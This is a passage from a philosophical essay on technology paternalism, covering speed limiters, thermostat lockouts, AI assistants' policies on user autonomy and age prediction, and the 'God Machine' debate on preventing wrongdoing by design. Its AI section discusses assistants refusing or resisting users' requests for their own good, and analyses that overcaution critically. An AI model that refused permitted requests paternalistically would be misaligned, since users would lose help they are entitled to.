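The two answers differ when a government requires the limiter in order to protect pedestrians and the car then applies it on an empty road. The limiter's function there is paternalistic, since it can protect only the driver, but judged by the government's motive it is a pedestrian safety rule that applies too broadly. The description based on motive is more useful because it shows how to fix the rule. If the rule is simply too broad, a sensor that relaxes the limit when no pedestrians are present would fix it. If legislators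 also want to keep the driver alive, the sensor won't satisfy them, and they must justify to him why they should protect him from his own choices.

Legislators often want to protect both the driver and other people. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019, which made intelligent speed assistance compulsory, names vehicle occupants and vulnerable road users in its title. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Besides a display, the manufacturer must provide a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or a function that reduces the engine's power. But the regulation requires that the driver always be able to exceed the limit, in practice by pressing the accelerator harder, and to switch the system off. The system comes on again the next time the car is started.

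The EU has ruled out the fourth strength for ordinary cars. Drivers can still override the system, as Spiekermann and Pallas wanted, but they have to do so again every morning. Having to repeat it is itself a mild form of steering, since many people will stop bothering. American cars of 1974 went further and would not start until the front seat belts were fastened. For heavy lorries and buses, EU law has long required limiters that the driver may not override, set at 90 and 100 kilometres an hour respectively. A lorry at speed is chiefly a danger to other people, so the stricter rule for lorries fits the difference between harm prevention and paternalism fairly well, whether or not its drafters intended this.

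### The thermostats in Colorado

Some devices restrain their users for reasons other than protecting them or an identifiable victim. In the case that opens Umbrello's *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion*, customers of the electricity company Xcel Energy in Colorado found that they could not change the temperature on their smart thermostats during a heatwave in the summer of 2022. They had joined a scheme called AC Rewards, and the company justified suspending their control by citing an energy emergency. People with old thermostats could still set them as they liked. The television station Denver7 reported at the time that the lockout affected about 22,000 households, which had received $100 for joining and $25 a year, and that it was the first time in the scheme's six years that customers could not override such an adjustment.

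Xcel locked the thermostats to keep the grid running. It did not claim that a warm house was good for its customers, though the lockout must have felt like paternalism to anyone who was hot and couldn't turn up the cooling. A defender could say that the lockout served these households too, because a blackout would have left them hotter still. That is true of the customers as a group, but each household's sacrifice made almost no difference to its own chance of a blackout, so in effect it gave up its cooling for everyone else.

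Umbrello concludes that a company can easily turn a banal device to another end once people depend on it. He says Xcel acted unilaterally, which is a little unfair to the company, since customers had accepted money for letting it adjust their thermostats. The real dispute is whether that permission covered an adjustment they could not undo. They had been able to override the adjustments for six years, which gave them reason to think it did not. The objection to Xcel is therefore about the terms of an agreement, and arguments about people's right to make their own mistakes do not address it.

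Workplaces often combine the two motives. Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, applied the idea of technology paternalism to British road maintenance and construction crews, and noted that the new devices also allow data capture in situations that were previously inaccessible. An employer who fits a sensor to protect a worker may find other uses for the data, and the worker cannot tell from the sensor which purpose it is serving.

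### The case for letting a device overrule people

Conly defends the strongest kind of paternalism, in which the government makes some choices impossible. Her opening example is a man about to drink anti-freeze that he thinks is a sports drink. Anyone would grab his arm, even if he had been told what it was and refused to believe it. She argues that many ordinary choices resemble this one. Psychologists and behavioural economists have found that people reason badly in predictable ways, and so they fail to reach their own goals. Most smokers, for example, wish they had never started. She would therefore ban cigarettes and trans fats, shrink restaurant portions, require people to save more and limit personal debt.

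Much of Conly's argument challenges the limits that other philosophers place on paternalism. Feinberg permits interference only with involuntary choices, but he describes those so broadly that they include many acts people would ordinarily call voluntary. It is also unclear when a person counts as informed. A motorcyclist without a helmet knows the figures but only "sort of" knows them, because he does not vividly imagine life with a brain injury. Conly also asks why a government that may tax cigarettes until people cannot afford them may not ban them, since the effect is the same. Because she finds no natural boundary, she proposes weighing benefits and drawbacks case by case, including the psychological burden on the people restrained.

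By her reasoning, there would be little difference between a car pedal stiff enough to deter nearly everyone and one that will not move. Her reasoning also suggests an argument for machines that she does not make. Enforcing a paternalistic law with police officers is expensive and intrusive. A limiter costs little, treats all drivers alike and humiliates nobody in public, so more restrictions would pass her test once devices could enforce them.

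Her best evidence is weaker now, however. She wrote that about 20 per cent of American adults smoked and took this as proof that education and incentives do not work well enough. By the early 2020s the figure had fallen to 11 or 12 per cent without a ban. Some former smokers have switched to vaping, and a ban might have worked faster, but the milder methods could clearly achieve more than she allowed. The argument about drawing lines also proves less than it seems to. There is no exact point at which a stiff pedal becomes immovable, but it still matters to a driver with an injured passenger whether he can push through the resistance.

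Conly also requires that an elected government make the paternalistic laws, because everybody is prone to bad reasoning and so no group has a special right to rule the rest. Her defence therefore covers a speed limiter that a parliament has voted for, but it does not obviously cover a similar restriction that a car company or software firm imposes on its own authority. The firm's managers are as prone to error as their customers, who cannot vote them out and can switch to another product only if one is available.

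A second argument for protective devices is that design always influences what people choose. A canteen has to put some dish first, and if people tend to take the first dish, it may as well be the salad. Every default setting favours somebody's idea of a good choice, so the designer may as well favour the user's good. Umbrello recalls a well-known example of purposeful design, in which the planner Robert Moses is supposed to have built low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses, which poorer and often black New Yorkers used, could not reach his beaches.

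Historians have disputed the story, but even if it is true, it shows how little the argument proves. In the story, Moses steers people without being paternalistic, since he is not trying to protect the bus passengers. Influence may well be unavoidable, but paternalism is avoidable because it requires a certain motive. The need for some default also does not justify a setting that users cannot change, since a default, such as putting salad first in a canteen, leaves the other options available.

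Consent given in advance is the best of the three defences, because where it holds, the intervention is not paternalistic. Someone who installs an app to nag him about his weight has consented to its reminders. (The philosopher Michael Kühler discussed paternalism in AI-driven health apps in the journal *Bioethics* in 2022.) British gamblers can exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months through a national scheme called GAMSTOP, and they cannot cancel early. When the software blocks a gambler who has signed up, it overrides what he wants at that moment to carry out a decision he made when he was calmer.

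Medical ethics usually requires continuing consent, which a patient may withdraw at any time, and Millar applies this rule to Jane's defibrillator. The rule would make the gambler's arrangement useless, because he expects to try to withdraw. Most people accept that Jane may withdraw and the gambler may not, because the two cases differ. The gambler set a limited term himself, with this temptation in mind. Jane agreed to a device that might save her, but nobody asked her to give up the right to change her mind. Xcel's customers were closer to Jane, since they had agreed to a scheme but probably few had pictured being unable to leave it on the hottest day of the year.

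### What a rule in a device leaves out

Critics of technology paternalism complain mainly that devices make no exceptions. *Technology Paternalism* (Tangens, 2024) is the speech for a satirical prize that German privacy campaigners gave to the trend. Its first example is a kettle that beeps when someone switches it on, lifts it or puts it back. The user cannot silence the beep or turn it down, so making tea wakes the household. The next example is the door alarm on new German express trains. The railway installed it under EU rules meant to help passengers with poor sight, and it sounds at more than 70 decibels. A representative of a Swiss organisation for blind people told the railway's critics that the signals were too loud, and that blind people lose their bearings when the whole station beeps.

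The trains also show how a device can act without knowing the people it protects. Whoever chose the volume was wrong about what blind passengers need, which a guard on the platform could have quickly learned. Human paternalists can make similar mistakes, as Hofmann's doctor does with the predictive test, but the patient can at least tell the doctor about his insurance.

A separate defect is that the user cannot appeal. A driver who persuades a police officer that he is taking someone to hospital may get an escort, but a speed limiter has no way to take his reasons into account, and the engineer who set it is not available. An override solves this when the user's own interests are at stake, which is why paternalistic devices in particular should have one. When others are in danger, an override gives the decision to the person the device is supposed to restrain, so an appeal would need to go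 to someone else. Spiekermann and Pallas mention a related difficulty in a research project on driver assistance, which aimed to build a system that the driver could always overrule and that could also carry out fully autonomous manoeuvres.

A better-informed device would answer the complaint about ignorance but bring a new danger, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung called the "hypernudge" in a 2017 article. An ordinary nudge is fixed and the same for everyone, like placing the salad in front of the lasagne. A hypernudge uses data about each person to rearrange their choices, tracks the response, and adjusts again, while also using data from everyone else on the network. Yeung thinks this makes it far more powerful. It is also harder to notice, because no one else sees the same arrangement, so people have nothing to compare theirs with.

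The hypernudge makes a motive somewhat harder to find. No designer decides that a certain man should see a certain suggestion at ten in the evening, because the software finds by trial that it works on him. But somebody did decide what counts as working. If the goal was his health, the hypernudge is paternalistic, and if it was the company's sales, it is salesmanship, however kindly worded. Tangens regards smooth, convenient systems of this type as the really dangerous ones, since people who hear a beep at least know they are being ordered about. She warns that "the alleged butler suddenly turns into a patriarch", but her evidence is mostly about advertising and paid recommendations, which suggests salesmanship more than paternalism.

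### AI assistants and their users' own good

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude change the old question of whether a machine can be paternalistic, because they can take account of what a person tells them and give a reason for holding back. Their makers also publish how far they want the assistants to protect people from themselves.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being but treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. When a user wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself, Claude should weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally favour autonomy. A user may also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when he talks about personal troubles, unless there are signs that he is at risk. This is close to Mill's position on the bridge, with signs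 of risk in place of the rotten planks. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, similarly aims to maximise adult users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.

Anthropic wants Claude to care, which raises the possibility that a machine could meet Dworkin's third condition by itself. Whether Claude believes anything about a user's good is disputed, and Anthropic says it is uncertain. The answer makes little difference here, because Anthropic trains the model to act on considerations about the user's good. People at the company are therefore acting as paternalists, or as opponents of paternalism, whatever goes on in the model.

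It is less clear that an assistant interferes with anyone when it declines to help. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell a man a cigar for the sake of the man's lungs leaves him free to buy one next door. The refusal has a paternalistic motive but takes away little liberty. The same is true when one assistant among several refuses, or when the information it withholds is in any library. Refusals would limit liberty more if most people came to read and write through two or three assistants with similar rules.

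Almost every theory of paternalism makes an exception for children, so who counts as a child matters a great deal. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as voice and image generation. The parent may also receive an alert if the system and OpenAI's reviewers find signs of acute distress. In most of these controls, the machine is a means for a parent's own paternalism. The alerts are different because the company decides what is serious enough to tell a parent.

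Age prediction applies to people who have no parent on the account. OpenAI began using it widely in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, when the person is active and how they use the service. If the estimate is uncertain, they get the restricted version, which limits graphic violence and sexual role play, among other things. Adults it misjudges can restore their access by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

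Feinberg spoke figuratively of the state treating adults as children, but here adults are literally mistaken for children. The mistake can be corrected, which makes it much milder than anything he had in mind, but the adult has to give a company a picture of his face to recover a freedom that he never gave anyone reason to take away. OpenAI can answer that the alternative is to let some children through, and that a selfie is a small burden compared with a child's safety. For those adults, the justification is the protection of other people, so the restriction is not paternalistic towards them and resembles the limiter on the empty road. Under Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, Claude should avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. That spares more adults and will presumably miss more children, although Anthropic requires its users to be adults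 in the first place.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harming people. Several of them work at AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that the project "risks morphing into paternalism" if a system contains hidden values and pushes users towards them. Their safeguard is to distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces the goals. A person who only wants his instructions followed could choose a system that does so.

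An assistant of the first type would sometimes resist its user's requests, with his permission. The gambler's self-exclusion shows that this can be legitimate, but the gambler specified one activity and one period, while a user who says "Help me to flourish" specifies neither. If that user asks two months later for help leaving a secure job to write novels, he may be betraying his higher-order goals or revising them, and the assistant has to treat the request as one or the other. If it always follows his latest request, his earlier authorisation has no effect, but if it doesn't, he has in effect appointed a guardian whose powers he never specified.

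One could try to avoid this by having the user state his values exactly. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) examines such a scheme, which Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed in 2015. The user gives each value on a list a weight between 0 and 1, for example 1 for not harming others, 0.5 for obeying the law and 0 for protecting the environment. The software scores each possible action by how far it upholds or compromises those values and recommends the best one. It can also warn the user that lack of sleep may be distorting his judgement. Savulescu and Maslen think the scheme respects the user's autonomy and even strengthens it.

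Klincewicz agrees that the scheme avoids paternalism but thinks it is useless for the same reason. He imagines John, whose racism stops him from reporting a policeman he sees abusing a Chinese man. John can give justice and benevolence the highest weight and still ignore the software's advice, because he thinks Chinese people do not count. Klincewicz would rather have a machine that gives John moral arguments from philosophical theories such as Kant's. This is more respectful than a locked pedal, because John can still reject the argument. But Klincewicz also hopes to take advantage of the "sometimes undue trust" that people place in automated systems, so that John might accept from a machine what he would dismiss from a neighbour. To that extent the machine would not be persuading him by reasons, and John would have a fair complaint even if every argument it gave was sound.

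## What is lost if a machine makes serious wrongdoing impossible?

In March 1870 the biologist T. H. Huxley told the Cambridge Young Men's Christian Society that he would at once agree to let some great power turn him into a sort of clock, wound up every morning, if it would make him always think what is true and do what is right. "The only freedom I care about is the freedom to do right," he said, and he would readily give his freedom to do wrong to anyone who wanted it.

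Huxley spoke only for himself, but the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who quoted the remark in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), wanted something similar for everybody. He thought people should design surroundings in which bad behaviour seldom occurs, instead of punishing it. He knew that critics would call the result "automatic goodness", and that T. S. Eliot had mocked those who dream of "systems so perfect that no one will need to be good". Skinner replied that surroundings already shape everyone's conduct, and that people give someone credit for behaving well mainly when they cannot see what made him do it.

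Skinner's reply proves less than he hoped, because even if every act has causes, it may matter whether they work through a person's own judgement or bypass it. In his novel *Walden Two* (1948), teachers give small children a lollipop dusted with sugar, so that a single lick will show, and let them eat it later if they haven't licked it. The children have to learn ways of resisting, such as putting the lollipop out of sight. Locking the lollipops in a cupboard until the afternoon would also stop the children from eating them early, but it would not teach them how to resist.

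### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012), describes an imaginary computer, completed in 2045, that monitors every human being's thoughts, desires and intentions and can alter them within nanoseconds. It intervenes only to prevent gravely immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the whole thing. It ignores petty theft and minor lies because its inventors think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent a greater evil.

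People know that the machine exists, but nobody feels it working. A man who would have strangled his neighbour believes that he changed his mind. Unlike Sheckley's watchbird, the machine acts before anyone raises a hand, and by stipulation it never mistakes swatting a fly for murder. It is not paternalistic, because it restrains the man for his neighbour's sake.

The case for the machine has five premises:

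1. Murder, torture and rape do their victims enormous harm.
2. The God Machine would prevent all such acts and interfere with nothing else.
3. Nobody has a right to commit these acts, so the freedom to commit them is worth very little.
4. People who would have behaved decently anyway still do so freely and deserve the same credit, because the machine never acts on them.
5. Interference with freedom is bad in itself, but the prevention of a much greater harm can justify it.

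Savulescu and Persson conclude that the God Machine would be justified and that the world would be better with it. They add that the law already forbids serious crime on pain of punishment, so the machine only makes impossible what people were never free to do. In a later reply to critics, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they concede that this is a bigger step than it sounds, because the law takes away only the freedom to murder, while the machine also takes away the ability. They accept the step because the acts are so terrible. The philosopher David DeGrazia, quoted in a review called *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, also warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, since moral behaviour is important "independently of how free it is".

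The premise about credit comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Persson and Savulescu imagine a "freaky mechanism" in a woman's brain that would force her to decide rightly if she began to decide wrongly. She decides rightly by herself, so the mechanism stays idle. She seems to deserve no less praise than someone without the mechanism who reasoned in the same way.

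Neither author expects anyone to build the God Machine. They ask whether anything could justify the dislike most people feel when they hear of it.

### Harris and the freedom to fall

The British bioethicist John Harris strongly objects to such a machine. He first raised his objection before the machine was proposed, in response to proposals to improve people's morals through drugs or genetic changes. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) recommended upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking instead. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that without the freedom to fall, good cannot be a choice, and there is no virtue in doing what one must. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) writes that being good means choosing, on the basis of evidence and argument, not to do wrong,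 rather than just happening to do no evil.

Harris compares the woman with the freaky mechanism to a man who does not know that the room he is in is locked. Persson and Savulescu agree that this man is not free to leave, but they say he stays freely, because he has decided to stay and the lock played no part in his decision. If he could try the door but does not bother, they think it would be peculiar for whether he stays freely to depend on something he freely declined to find out.

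Harris answers with cases in which people lose something without noticing. A government secretly cancels a man's passport, but he never tries to travel. A dying patient hoards painkillers for an overdose, the God Machine swaps them for sugar pills, and the patient dies without needing the overdose. In a third case, Harris himself loses his Italian overnight but never needs to speak it again. He thinks it is obvious that each person has suffered a real loss.

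Harris is right about that, but it does not contradict what Persson and Savulescu say about the locked room. John Locke, who invented the example, held that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. A decent person under the God Machine likewise refrains from murder voluntarily but is not at liberty to commit it. Harris's examples also all involve things worth having: the passport, the pills and the knowledge of Italian. He needs a case in which someone is worse off for losing an ability that is useful only for committing a grave wrong, and few people would miss such an ability as they would miss a language.

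The two sides also disagree about the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Harris argues that anyone who thinks responsibility does not require alternatives must give up this principle too. Persson and Savulescu reply that the principle requires only that people can do what they ought to do. Everyone under the machine can fulfil the duty to refrain from murder. The machine makes it impossible to commit murder, but no duty requires anyone to do that.

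Harris's account of goodness as choosing for reasons is stronger, and his opponents partly accept it. They say that the freaky mechanism does not count as moral enhancement, because it leaves a person's motives unchanged and only removes the ability to decide wrongly. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, notes that they have taken care to say the same of the God Machine. Harris regards this as a retreat, because in 2008 they wanted compulsory moral enhancement powerful enough to "ensure" that nobody used weapons of mass destruction, and now they write about improving motivation.

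This is hardly a contradiction, since someone can want both careful drivers and crash barriers. But the admission matters because a world with the God Machine might contain as much hatred as this one. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that a person who loses only the freedom to act may keep his immoral motives. People who wanted fewer murders will get what they hoped for, but those who hoped the machine would make people good will be disappointed.

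Harris also objects that under the machine nobody could learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from petty larceny and tax evasion. For the worst acts, they quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents tormenting their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". Harris had called the machine "a million times worse than Milton's God", who permits such things for the sake of human freedom. Douglas (2013), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, compares this kind of objection to the free-will defence in theology, which holds that a good God allows evil because the freedom to do it is so valuable. People who find that defence unconvincing in theology have little reason to accept it here.

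Persson and Savulescu ask why people should object to a computer that reads every mind when billions are comfortable with a God who does. One answer is that a computer may malfunction, but they reply that a God who allows the torture of children does not look reliable either. However, people would build the computer and could change its purpose, which believers do not usually think is true of God. Sparrow (2014), in *Better living through chemistry*, objects that the machine could make people unfree even when it does not interfere with them, because others would hold power over them.

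Harris had already replied to the original paper in *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), where he compares accepting the machine to selling oneself into slavery. This is an exaggeration if the machine does only what its inventors say, since a master does much more to a slave than forbid murder. But Harris doubts that the machine would keep to its programme. A machine able to make moral judgements might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born without them. The example is lurid, but the watchbirds go wrong in much the same way, and Savulescu and Persson avoid the problem only by stipulating that their machine would not.

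### Little Alex

In "Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?" (2017), the philosopher Michael Hauskeller uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962) to reach a conclusion close to Harris's. The novel's narrator, the teenage thug Alex, goes to prison for killing a woman. Doctors inject him with a drug that makes him violently sick while they show him films of cruelty, until the mere thought of hurting anyone makes him sick. The prison chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses the bad may be in some way better than a man who has the good imposed on him. Hauskeller defends the view that the bad can sometimes be better than the good, though he admits it sounds paradoxical.

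In "Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom" (2018), the legal scholar John Danaher reconstructed and criticised the argument. It starts from the reaction that the treatment robbed Alex of something valuable, even though he is now harmless. On this view, he lost his freedom to do wrong, so that freedom must be good in itself, and a technology that removed it from everyone would make the world worse in at least one important respect.

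Danaher thinks moral freedom acts like a catalyst, making good things better and bad things worse, but is not good in itself. A freely chosen rescue is better than a compelled one, and a freely chosen murder is worse than a fatal accident. If he is right, a murderer's freedom adds nothing good to weigh against the victim's death. He also doubts that moral enhancement has to undermine moral freedom.

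The idea of a catalyst fits ordinary reactions to murder better than Hauskeller's view does. Nobody comforts a widow by telling her that the killer chose freely. But Hauskeller can still object that, if freedom is a catalyst, a machine that took away moral freedom would make good acts less good, including those of people who were never going to hurt anyone. The reply must be the idle mechanism argument, that decent people still act for their own reasons.

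Alex is also a poor test of the God Machine. His treatment leaves him unable to defend himself or to bear the classical music he loved, because the doctors played it with the films. When he behaves well, he does so to stop feeling sick. Readers may recoil from any of these effects, and the God Machine would have none of them. It might still trouble people, but Alex's case cannot show how much of readers' unease comes from the loss of freedom alone.

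### Can a machine remove only an intention?

The debate so far has rested on the assumption that a machine could delete a murderous intention without changing anything else about the person. Young questions whether this is intelligible, since on the usual account of action, an intention arises from what a person wants and what he believes will achieve it. Take a man who wants his business partner dead for the insurance money, knows how to cut the brakes on her car, and sees nothing wrong with doing so. If the machine deletes only his intention, he still has the same reasons to kill her and may well form the intention again. To stop him permanently, the machine would have to reduce his greed, confuse him about how brakes work, or give him scruples. Any of these is a larger change, and with enough of them it becomes doubtful whether the person who gives up the plan is the same agent who made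 it.

A defender can point out that people often drop plans because the telephone rings or the mood passes, and they don't become someone else. Many killings happen in anger, and a few minutes of forgetfulness might prevent those. The man with the brakes is a harder case, because the machine might have to interrupt him daily for years, leaving him baffled by his own indecision. Young's doubt therefore weakens the promise that the machine would interfere with people only slightly, especially for patient killers, but it does not show that the machine is impossible.

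It also matters when the machine steps in. If it waited until the killer confronted his victim, it would leave more of the killer's choice intact. But Young observes that the victim would then discover that someone wanted to murder him, and the two could hardly go on as before. Young suggests that this may favour stopping the plan earlier. If the machine did so, however, the business partner would keep having lunch with a man without knowing that he had decided forty times to kill her.

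When a police officer seizes a killer's arm, the killer has still chosen murder, and other people can blame him, lock him up or hope that he repents. The God Machine would change his mind instead, so others would have nothing to blame him for and he would never find out what he was ready to do. Harris's objection therefore has much less force against a machine that restrains only the body. A thief whom a watchbird stuns as he takes aim has already exercised the freedom Harris cares about, the freedom to choose wrongly. There is a case for changing people's minds only if physical restraint would work less well.

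Young also objects that people under the God Machine would seem unable to give themselves or anyone else credit for refraining from terrible acts, because everyone would know that such acts were impossible. In the actual world, a person who refrains knows that she could have done otherwise. The freaky mechanism does not answer this objection, because the woman who carries it does not know about it. Some people in the God Machine story, the Freedom Lovers, enrol on a moral enhancement course in pursuit of what Savulescu and Persson call complete freedom. Young doubts that they could ever achieve it, because grossly immoral acts would remain closed to them. The loss of praise is probably real but small, since few people expect praise for not committing murder.

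### Locks, safes and cockpit doors

The same question arises in law over prevention by design, which means making it impossible for people to do what the law forbids instead of punishing them afterwards. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the wider practice "technological management", and his *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* describes how it could gradually displace morality. A criminal law leaves people to decide whether to obey it, and some obey because they think the forbidden act is wrong. Surveillance and DNA records give them a stronger selfish reason to obey, which may crowd out the moral one. Once technology makes the offence impossible, they no longer need to ask what they ought to do.

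Brownsword minds this because he thinks human dignity, in its most basic sense, lies in freely doing the right thing for the right reason. He argues that regulators everywhere must protect the conditions people need to live, choose their own ends, and develop morally. A device that secures people's lives may weaken their moral development. He imagines two responses. "Unrestricted moralists" want people to do right freely in all matters, including those on which everyone's life or freedom depends. "Restricted moralists" can accept a technical fix for those matters and insist on free moral choice only in the others. Brownsword leaves open whether the first view has a rational basis once rules have failed, and whether the second leaves people enough to decide for themselves.

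For murder, at least, there is a good reason to prefer the restricted view. Even someone who cared only about moral freedom would have to count the victim's freedom as well as the killer's. Stopping a murder takes one option from the killer, but it preserves all the moral choices the victim would make in the rest of their life.

Ordinary locks are a problem for the view that prevention by design corrupts people. Brownsword admits that locks on doors and safes do not seem to have fatally damaged morality in previous centuries. He answers that a concerted state programme is different from scattered private precautions, and that a difference of degree can still matter, as when a rise in temperature becomes uncomfortable. After September 2001 airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down, and it would be odd to worry that passengers had lost the chance to choose not to hijack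 the plane. But in March 2015 such a door kept out a Germanwings captain who was trying to prevent a mass murder. His co-pilot had locked him out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board, including himself.

The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr was concerned with much smaller wrongs. His essay "Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue" (2010) is about software that prevents people from copying digital works such as music and films. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people become honest by practising honesty, and someone who has never been able to copy a film has had no practice in deciding not to. Brownsword sums up Kerr's position as the claim that moral virtue is not to be automated. Kerr's argument resembles Kant's complaint about the walking cart and, like Tocqueville's prediction about small rules, is a conjecture about habit. People who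 grow up around locked doors still become honest because other doors are unlocked and give them practice, so Kerr's worry becomes more serious as locks spread.

In his 2013 article "Should We Make Crime Impossible?", the American law professor Michael Rich calls devices that make crime impossible "impossibility structures". His leading example is a car that detects alcohol and will not move if the driver is drunk. In 2021 Congress told the American road-safety regulator to require technology to prevent impaired driving in new cars, but the regulator missed its November 2024 deadline.

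Drunk driving is unusually well suited to prevention by machine. A drunk driver is in no state to weigh reasons, so a car that stops him from driving takes away little that Harris or Kerr values. Hardly anyone drives drunk on principle, and the likely victims are other people. But as with the speed limiter, the driver has no way to appeal, and a woman who has had three glasses of wine may need to drive away from a violent husband.

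Brownsword discusses a similar emergency in a self-driving car, whose passengers may want to take an injured stranger to hospital, and suggests that designers may need to provide an override. He thinks some communities might even want an override that lets passengers do the wrong thing, though he sees the danger. His more practical suggestion is to make the moral decision earlier. If a community debates what its machines may do and agrees on the terms, which he calls a "social licence", its members have exercised their judgement before the machine acts. This works for those who took part in the debate, but their children would inherit the machine and need a way to reopen the question.

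### Breaking an unjust law

On 1 December 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Police arrested her, the city's black residents boycotted the buses for more than a year, and the federal courts ended segregation on them. Brownsword cites the technology critic Evgeny Morozov's discussion of Parks when he asks whether technological management would leave room for civil disobedience. A bus with doors that counted passengers by race, and admitted a black passenger only when no white passenger would need the seat, could have enforced the same law without a driver's orders or the police. Such a bus would have kept Parks from boarding, so she would have had no chance to refuse to give up a seat.

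When a machine stops someone from breaking an unjust law, the public loses something as well as that person. Disobedience shows other people that the law is unjust and forces officials to defend it in court. Human enforcement also gives many people a chance to refuse to take part. Before the American Civil War, northern juries sometimes refused to convict people who had illegally helped runaway slaves. If a machine had made that help impossible, those cases would never have reached a jury.

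Protests like Rosa Parks's are no reason to keep murder possible. She hurt nobody, and a machine that prevented only murder, torture and rape would not have stopped her. Political assassination is a harder case. In July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg planted a bomb that was meant for Hitler but killed four other people, including a stenographer. Persson and Savulescu would have the machine prevent the killing of "innocent and non-consenting people", which does not cover Hitler but may well cover the stenographer. They can reply that a God Machine in Germany would have prevented the Nazi murders, so nobody would have needed a bomb. This is a good reply as long as the machine also prevents killings that a state orders, because a machine that restrained citizens but exempted officials would be worse than no machine.

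Someone has to decide which acts the machine prevents, and Harris asks how anyone could challenge or review it. Persson and Savulescu suggest regular review by an elected assembly, which would decide borderline cases. But they would put some acts, such as killing and torturing the innocent, on a permanent black list, and others on a permanent white list. If members of the assembly were about to vote to remove an act from either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu justify this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, and cite Hitler's rise to power.

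This arrangement goes further than the unalterable creed that Kant condemned, because the members of his synod could still have noticed that they disagreed with their oath. A ban on torturing children is hard to dispute, but the terms "innocent" and "non-consenting" leave much unsettled about war, execution, abortion and the care of the dying. To keep his discussion short, Young defines gross immorality as whatever most members of a society agree is grossly immoral. By that definition, a God Machine in sixteenth-century Europe would have changed the minds of heretics without their noticing. If its builders had also made the list permanent, nobody could have corrected it, because the machine would have changed the mind of anyone about to vote for the correction.

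### From murder to petty theft

The freedom to fall is a poor reason for letting a murder happen. So are praise, moral practice and learning from mistakes, since in each case the victim would suffer for somebody else's improvement. The objections that do apply concern how the machine prevents murder. It may misidentify a murder, as the watchbirds did, or its owners may use it for something else. It may alter a person's mind when physical restraint would have been enough, or permanently fix a disputed definition of murder. None of these objections implies that the killer should have been free to succeed, and a machine that avoided them would be hard to oppose.

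Lesser wrongs do less harm, and being able to commit them is more valuable. If the machine made lying impossible, people could rely on every statement they heard, but they could no longer learn whom to trust, because they can judge a friend's character by his honesty only if he could have lied. Kerr's point about practice and Danaher's point that freedom makes good acts better also apply here. Keeping promises, repaying small debts and returning lost wallets give people most of their experience of behaving well when they could have behaved badly. The argument from unjust laws applies too, because most civil disobedience consists of minor offences such as trespass or sitting in a forbidden seat.

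Savulescu and Persson draw the line in roughly the right place, but it may not stay there. One of Young's objections is that there is a slippery slope, and Persson and Savulescu's own rule for borderline acts suggests how it could begin. They say the case for preventing a permitted act grows stronger if people start committing it often. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim wrote in 1895 that in a society of saints, faults that seem trivial elsewhere would cause the scandal that crimes cause in ordinary societies. Similarly, an assembly that had abolished murder would still have a worst remaining offence to discuss at every session, and could quickly use the machine to abolish that too.

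## What happened when machines were first given the work of keeping order?

Governments have used simple machines to keep order for more than a century, though none has built anything like the God Machine. Traffic lights, seat-belt interlocks, electronic tags and road cameras each took over a decision or some supervision that people had handled before, and none of them could revise its own rules. Public reactions to these machines varied widely. Traffic lights became so ordinary that few people think of them as control, while Congress abolished the American seat-belt interlock little more than a year after it appeared.

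### Traffic lights

In 1914 an engineer named James Hoge put up red and green lights at a crossing in Cleveland, Ohio. A policeman worked them with a switch from a booth on the pavement, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of the Stoplight*. At first, then, the policeman still made all the decisions, and the machine only made his orders easier to see. This helped because, according to the same article, few drivers paid attention to the officers who already stood at the most dangerous crossroads, blowing whistles and waving their arms.

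After a year, Cleveland's public safety director wrote that the public was pleased with the signal. He thought it made the crossing safer and sped up traffic, and he wrote that it "largely controls pedestrians". He was praising his own city's project, so his account is weak evidence that the lights prevented accidents, but it suggests that nobody was demanding their removal.

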